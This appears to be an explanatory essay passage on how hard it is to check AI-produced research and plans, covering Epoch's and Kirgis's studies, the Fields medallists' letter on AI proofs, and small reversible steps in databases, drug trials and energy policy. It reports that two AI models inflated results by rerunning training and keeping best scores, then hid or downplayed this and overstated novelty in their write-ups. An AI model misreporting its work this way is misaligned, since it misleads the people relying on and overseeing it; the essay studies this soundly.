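Like plans, research papers can be hard to check, because a new result often has no reference model. Benchmarks usually avoid this problem by asking AI to repeat work that people have already done. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that without such a reference, someone must judge the research itself, and a paper can look sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

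*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The test compared their work with a recent human method that was hidden from them, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

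On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and comparing scores after similar training times reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun almost identical training and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Scores vary by chance between runs, so if the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above that method's average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

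Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research such an AI produces, which makes the AI less useful. However, a program could rerun training with new random seeds, which would expose the inflated scores. Judging whether a method is new is harder to automate. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in how researchers set up such an evaluation can produce very different verdicts.

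### Papers graded by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed human judges. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. People who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

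They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but its research judgment was poor. One question was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could help, which was a broader claim than its experiments could support.

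Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation. The agent abandoned its more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and it supplied a script to reproduce its results. A program could therefore have confirmed the numbers in both papers, but it wouldn't have revealed their main weaknesses.

The agent's own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. It is also unclear how good the reviewing system was, because both papers were bad and a system that rejected everything would have had the same record.

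The human grading took days per paper, and few people can judge an answer as well as someone who has spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees of the NeurIPS conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

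Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. AI companies have since released stronger models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

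### Correct results that nobody understands

Research by AI has been far more successful in mathematics, where it has raised a different problem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that companies treat solutions as the goal, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

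A solution to a famous math problem used to be good evidence of new understanding, because people could rarely find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument and connecting it to other work, until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI can now produce a correct proof before anyone has understood or simplified it. The proof checker Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but it can't show whether anyone has learned a method they could use elsewhere.

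In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's main goal. Mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding to solve problems or solve problems to gain understanding. He also agrees that people learn from attempting problems. During a failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11, he discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

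In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs were already too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen suggests that a community of mathematicians could study AI proofs as it has studied those long human proofs.

Understanding a plan makes it easier to adapt. A power company could follow a correct plan for its grid without knowing why it works, but if a line fails or demand changes, its engineers will need to know which parts they can safely alter. They could ask an AI for a new plan, but would then have to check that one too, perhaps with much less time.

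### Small, reversible steps

When people can't check a whole plan in advance, they can sometimes carry out a small part, observe the result and undo it if necessary. Database engineers do this routinely. To change how a company stores its customers' addresses, they might:

1. Add a new column to the database and keep the old one.
2. Change the software so that it writes each new address to both columns.
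3. Copy the older addresses across and compare the two columns.
4. Let the software read from the new column for 1% of customers, and then for everyone.
5. Delete the old column after a few weeks without problems.

Until the last step, the engineers can return to the old column within minutes. The 1% trial can expose faults they didn't foresee while affecting few customers.

This approach can miss the same rare faults that ordinary testing misses. It also works only if the problem appears before the next step and someone notices it.

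In drug trials, proceeding in small steps can limit even irreversible harm. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received a new antibody at intervals too short to show how the first would react before the others were dosed. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators have since recommended a pause after the first person receives a new drug, which could have protected all but the first volunteer in London.

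Small steps are less useful for an energy plan. A trial of solar subsidies in one town would not have attracted the investors who overwhelmed Spain's national scheme. Steps that each look reversible can also add up to an irreversible change. A government can reopen a power station a month after closing it, but after ten years the staff will have found other jobs and the equipment may be unusable. And if a plan has ten steps and each takes three years to show its effects, a government that checked the effects of each step before taking the next would need 30 years to carry it out, even if an AI had written the plan in an afternoon.

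Limited checking time is therefore best used on irreversible steps. For a database migration, that means testing the backup before deleting the old column. For an energy plan, it might mean a long independent review before demolishing a power station, but only a short one before a tariff change that the government can reverse the following year.
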